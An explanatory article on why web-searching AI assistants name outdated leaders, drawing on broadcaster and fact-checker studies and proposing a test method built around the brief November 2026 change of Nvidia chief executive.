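At the end of May 2025, Finnish and Dutch broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini "Who is the Pope?" All three named the late Pope Francis instead of his successor, Leo XIV. The replies, which the EBU published, seem to show three different faults. Gemini cited nothing and suggested looking for articles on the Dutch broadcaster's website, so it may never have searched. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death right after calling him the current pope. ChatGPT cited the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and the cited source had the correct information about Leo, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

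When an assistant that can search the web names the wrong leader, a tester has to distinguish between three possible causes. The assistant may not have searched. It may have retrieved an out-of-date page, such as one written during an episode. Or it may have retrieved a correct page and still given the name it learned in training. Better search results would fix only the second problem.

### How late assistants were with lasting changes

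The pope replies come from a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 of the replies and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of the replies and included claims that the cited page doesn't support.

Some of the names were long out of date. DW also reports that ChatGPT named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. In an earlier BBC round, with answers from December 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot said Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on a British test, reports that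 DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September 2026.

| Assistant | Person named as in office | Time since the successor took over |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Pope Francis | 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT | Olaf Scholz, German chancellor | about a month |
| DeepSeek | Keir Starmer, British prime minister | 8 weeks |
| ChatGPT, Copilot | Rishi Sunak, British prime minister | 5 months |
| ChatGPT | Jens Stoltenberg, NATO secretary general | about 8 months |
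| ChatGPT, Copilot | Nicola Sturgeon, Scottish first minister | over 18 months |

Somebody picked out these errors because they were striking, so they don't show the typical delay. They do show that an assistant can be weeks late in reporting even a change of leader that made headlines everywhere, and many short episodes are over by then.

The broadcasters could trace some errors to a cause. Copilot's answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC was that NATO had 30 members and Sweden had yet to join, because it accurately repeated an outdated CBC story from 2023. Gemini, by contrast, cited a White House page with the correct information in May 2025 but still treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility.

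47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened two months earlier, and the toll was no longer changing much. Yle's reviewers noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. Assistants should have the same problem with short-lived changes of leader, which also produce contradictory articles a few days apart. The 47% rate shouldn't carry over, though, because a death toll is harder to report than a name.

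The study's rates are a poor forecast for current assistants because the replies date from mid-2025 and came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and because the questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. That request may well have led the assistants to older pages than an ordinary search would.

In January 2026, as Wired reported, ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. From such a reply alone, a tester can't tell whether the assistant didn't search or searched and found only pages from before the event.

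Assistants with search also rarely admit that they don't know. In the broadcasters' study, they declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions. The monitoring company NewsGuard, quoted by the EBU, found that chatbots' refusal rate on news topics fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, as they adopted live search.

### Separating the three causes

The tester asks the same question in four ways, each time in a new conversation and with any memory of earlier conversations switched off.

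1. Search off. This gives the model's answer from training alone.
2. Search on, with the assistant free to decide whether to use it. The tester saves the search terms, the full text of every page the assistant received, and the time.
3. Search on, with an instruction to search before answering.
4. Search off again, but with the pages saved in step 2 pasted into the question.

Only step 2 resembles ordinary use. The tester scores it with the same labels as closed-book answers and uses the other steps to explain errors in step 2.

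| In the log of a wrong answer | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The assistant relied on its training | See whether step 3 gives the right name |
| A search, but no page with the current holder | Out-of-date pages | Add one up-to-date page in step 4 |
| A search, and a page with the current holder | The model passed over that page | Repeat step 4 with only that page |

The last row needs its check because the wrong answer could have more than one cause. If the model answers correctly without the other pages, those pages caused the error. If it still gives the old name, and does the same with search off, it is probably relying on its training rather than the remaining page. It might also have misread that page, so the tester should try a second one with plainer wording.

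Saving only the cited pages isn't enough, because citations are a poor record of what an assistant received. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of replies (72% for Gemini). Pages also change after an assistant retrieves them. The Yle address that ChatGPT cited looks like a topic page, where the newest articles replace older ones. If so, Leo's name could have been missing when ChatGPT retrieved the page and present when a journalist checked it. A copy saved at retrieval would have shown whether the name was there.

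Many consumer apps don't show the text they retrieve. The versions that companies sell to programmers often show more, but they may search differently from the app, so the tester should say which one they tested. Switching search off can also change the hidden instructions that a company gives its model. Step 4 has the same drawback, so a small difference between the steps means little.

### Nvidia in November 2026

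Jensen Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026 and was chief executive again 11 days later, Business Standard reports. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in the interim and then returned to her old post. The board rejected Huang's offer to return, then voted unanimously on Monday 23 November to reinstate him, according to *Nvidia Board Unanimously Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani, 2026).

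Nobody seems to have published what assistants answered during those days, so what follows is a proposed test. These are the correct answers to "Who is the chief executive of Nvidia?"

| Date of the question | Correct answer | Likely source of a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November or earlier | Huang | – |
| 12 November | depends on the hour | – |
| 13–22 November | Kress, interim | "Huang": training, or a page from before the episode |
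| 23 November | depends on the hour | – |
| 24 November or later | Huang | "Kress": a page from the episode |

The table assumes that Kress took over on the day Huang left. The news articles imply this but don't give the date of her appointment. They also disagree about whether Huang resigned, as Business Standard writes, or was ousted by the board, as Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang* writes. Listed American companies must report a change of chief executive to the regulator within four business days, so Nvidia's filing should settle both points. Until the tester has read it, the timeline should record only that he left.

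If a model's training ended before November 2026, it can get the answer "Kress" only from a page or from something the user wrote, because no training text could have called her interim chief executive. The answer "Huang" after the 23rd is ambiguous, as "Altman" was for OpenAI, because the model could have found it in a search or remembered it from training. The tester should therefore also ask for everyone who has led Nvidia since 1 November, in order. From the 24th the correct answer is Huang, Kress, Huang, which a model can't give without having found something about the change.

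The list of ousted founders in Entrepreneur Middle East is a good example of a page written before an episode was over. The 19 November version uses the present tense to describe Kress as interim chief executive and the board as searching for a permanent one. This was correct that day but wrong four days later, and it will stay wrong unless an editor changes it. The entry just below, on Sam Altman, includes his reinstatement. A model that reads the list in December finds one founder who came back within days and another who apparently didn't.

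A third question based on this page is "Is Nvidia looking for a new chief executive?" The answer was yes on 19 November and has been no since the 23rd. Articles published after the board refused but before it changed its mind could mislead even more, because a refusal seems final. Huamani says only that the refusal came shortly before the reinstatement, so the tester has to find its date before asking about it.

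Wording could matter more here than in closed-book questions, since it affects which pages the assistant finds. "Who is Nvidia's new CEO?" may well bring up articles about Kress that "Who is the CEO of Nvidia?" would not, so both are worth asking.

### Why the score can jump overnight

Suppose a tester had asked an assistant 20 times on 18 November and 20 times on 25 November, and it behaved exactly the same way on both days. The numbers are made up.

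| What the assistant did | Replies | 18 November | 25 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't search | 4 | Huang (wrong) | Huang (right) |
| Found only pages from before the episode | 3 | Huang (wrong) | Huang (right) |
| Found a current page but answered from training | 2 | Huang (wrong) | Huang (right) |
| Relied on a page from 13–18 November | 2 | Kress (right) | Kress (wrong) |
| Relied on the newest page | 9 | Kress (right) | Huang (right) |

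The assistant's accuracy rises from 55% on 18 November to 90% on 25 November, although it searches and reads no better. Nine of its 18 correct answers on the 25th come from the same faults that produced wrong answers on the 18th. A test that began after Huang's return would measure 90% accuracy without detecting the faults behind those nine answers.

The tester has to be asking questions already when an episode starts, and nobody knows when that will be. The practical solution is to ask daily questions about a fixed set of perhaps fifty offices. When one of them changes hands, the tester adds the questions about the episode and keeps asking them for at least a month after it ends. The other offices serve as controls.

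A tester who missed the Nvidia episode can still run part of this test. Frozen pages stay online, so the questions for dates after 23 November work as well in December as in November. For a date within the episode, the tester can give a model only pages published by 19 November, tell it that today is 19 November, and ask who leads the company. This tests how the model reads the pages but not whether it would have found them.

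### Answers that change from day to day

Daily questioning on this scale is feasible. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, for a total of up to 7,700 replies. Its staff labelled replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

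Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But several models changed their answer to a question from day to day, even though the correct answer hadn't changed. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they said 2022 on some days and 2025, the correct answer (the women's European Championship), on others. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the asylum support rate as £8.86 a week, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

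One of Gemini's errors would be hard to find without checking its sources. On 4 August it said 12,210 people had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result was wrong because it still included arrivals on 1 August. An assistant could make a similar mistake with an episode by inferring who was in charge from two articles instead of finding one that names the person.

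This variation should also appear in short episodes, where it is a bigger problem. If an assistant has a constant 60% chance of naming Kress, and the tester asks once a day from 13 to 22 November, the answer will switch about four times in ten days (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 9 ≈ 4.3). The tester could easily mistake one of those switches for the day the assistant caught up. Asking ten times a day lets the tester compare the variation within a day with the change from one day to the next.

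An assistant may also keep giving wrong answers after a correct page exists. In a separate exercise, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and faked content before and after publishing its articles on them. Several models gave misinformation both times.

### Which errors a short episode makes worse

Assistants are likely to skip the search at least as often in a short episode. Huang was the only chief executive Nvidia had ever had, so nothing in a model's training text suggests that the name needs checking. Prime ministers change often enough that a cautious model might look up the current one.

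An assistant's delay in picking up news is harder to detect when a change is soon reversed. DeepSeek's eight-week-old error about Starmer was still visible in September because the change lasted. An assistant with the same delay would have named Huang on all ten full days of Kress's term, then been right again when Huang returned, without ever picking up the change. Most partial answers should come from assistants that pick up the departure quickly and the return slowly.

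Out-of-date pages are less likely to mislead an assistant after a reversed change than after a lasting one. For Nvidia, the newest pages and years of older ones name Huang, and only 11 days' worth name Kress. After a brief succession, from A to B to C, the old pages are all wrong because they name either A or B. The errors about Scholz and the pope are therefore better evidence about a case like Truss and Sunak than about Nvidia.

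The hardest finding to apply to assistants that search the web is how far a model relies on its training when a page contradicts it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether claims were true, first without evidence and then with it. They called a model confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time without evidence. When a model was confident and wrong, correct evidence changed its verdict in only 25–44% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 corrected its verdict 41% of the time when it had been confident and 67% of the time when its earlier verdicts had varied.

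In another test, GPT-4o altered names or meanings in real evidence to make it false. This false evidence overturned correct and confident verdicts in 28–70% of cases. Llama 3 8B was much more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

In the Nvidia episode, a model needs both kinds of judgement within two weeks. On 18 November, it has to trust a page about Kress over its training. On 25 November, it has to trust its training over such a page if the page is a week old. A model that always answers "Huang" is wrong on the first date but right on the second, when its stubbornness can look like good judgement. To get both answers right for good reasons, a model has to use the dates on the pages.

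It is unclear how strongly a model's training would influence it here. Sun and colleagues found that models were generally more willing to accept news from after their cutoff than to revise a confident error, and Kress's appointment was post-cutoff news. Their equivalent of a frozen page is also a harsher test than a real one, because the altered evidence was never true, whereas the article of 19 November once was.

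### Assistants that keep notes

Some assistants store facts from earlier conversations, or from pages they have read, and look them up later. A stored name may be out of date, so the assistant can still name the wrong leader even when today's search results are correct.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested such memories with 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Every version of a fact went into the memory as a separate note, in date order, and the question asked for the current version. A common search method looks for notes similar to the question, but every version is about equally similar because each names the same athlete. The search put an outdated note first 53% of the time.

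Moving the newer note to the top raised the share of correct first notes from 46% to 93%, but the old versions were still in the list. Two models read the notes. When the notes had no dates, the share of correct answers rose by only 7 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and fell by 23 points for Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the share of correct answers from both models.

| Notes given to the model | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen, with years | GLM-4.6 | GLM, with years |
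|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, by similarity | 56% | 96% | 61% | 96% |
| The same, newer of the top two first | 33% | 96% | 68% | 94% |
| All versions, current one nearly always first | 33% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Only the latest version of each fact | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The last two rows are the best comparison, because for every question the first note was the same in both and only the rest of the list differed. Without dates, the extra notes lowered Qwen's score by 66 percentage points and GLM's by almost 30. With a year next to each note, the difference nearly vanished.

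The harm from seeing old and new versions together should also occur with short episodes, and probably with search results, since an assistant reads several pages at once. The repair may not carry over, because all three notes about Nvidia (Huang, Kress, Huang) would be dated 2026, and a model couldn't use the year to choose between them. The notes would need to include the day. StaleBench can't test this because its facts are dated only by year, so an 11-day change wouldn't show up.

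Like checking only the name in an answer, Murshed's scoring can't distinguish old information from current information after a reversed change. If a fact goes from A to B and back to A, any note with the value A counts as current. A memory that returned an October note about Huang would get full marks on 24 November. The tester should record which note the assistant retrieved as well as the name in it.

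To test an assistant's memory, the tester can give it the three Nvidia facts in separate conversations and ask for the chief executive in a fourth. The test is worth repeating with the facts out of order, because Murshed's main results assume that notes arrive in the order the facts became true, and a frozen page breaks that assumption. An assistant that first reads the article of 19 November on 1 December may store "Kress is interim chief executive" as its latest information and overwrite the correct note about Huang. If it files the note under the article's date instead, the reinstatement of 23 November remains the newest entry.
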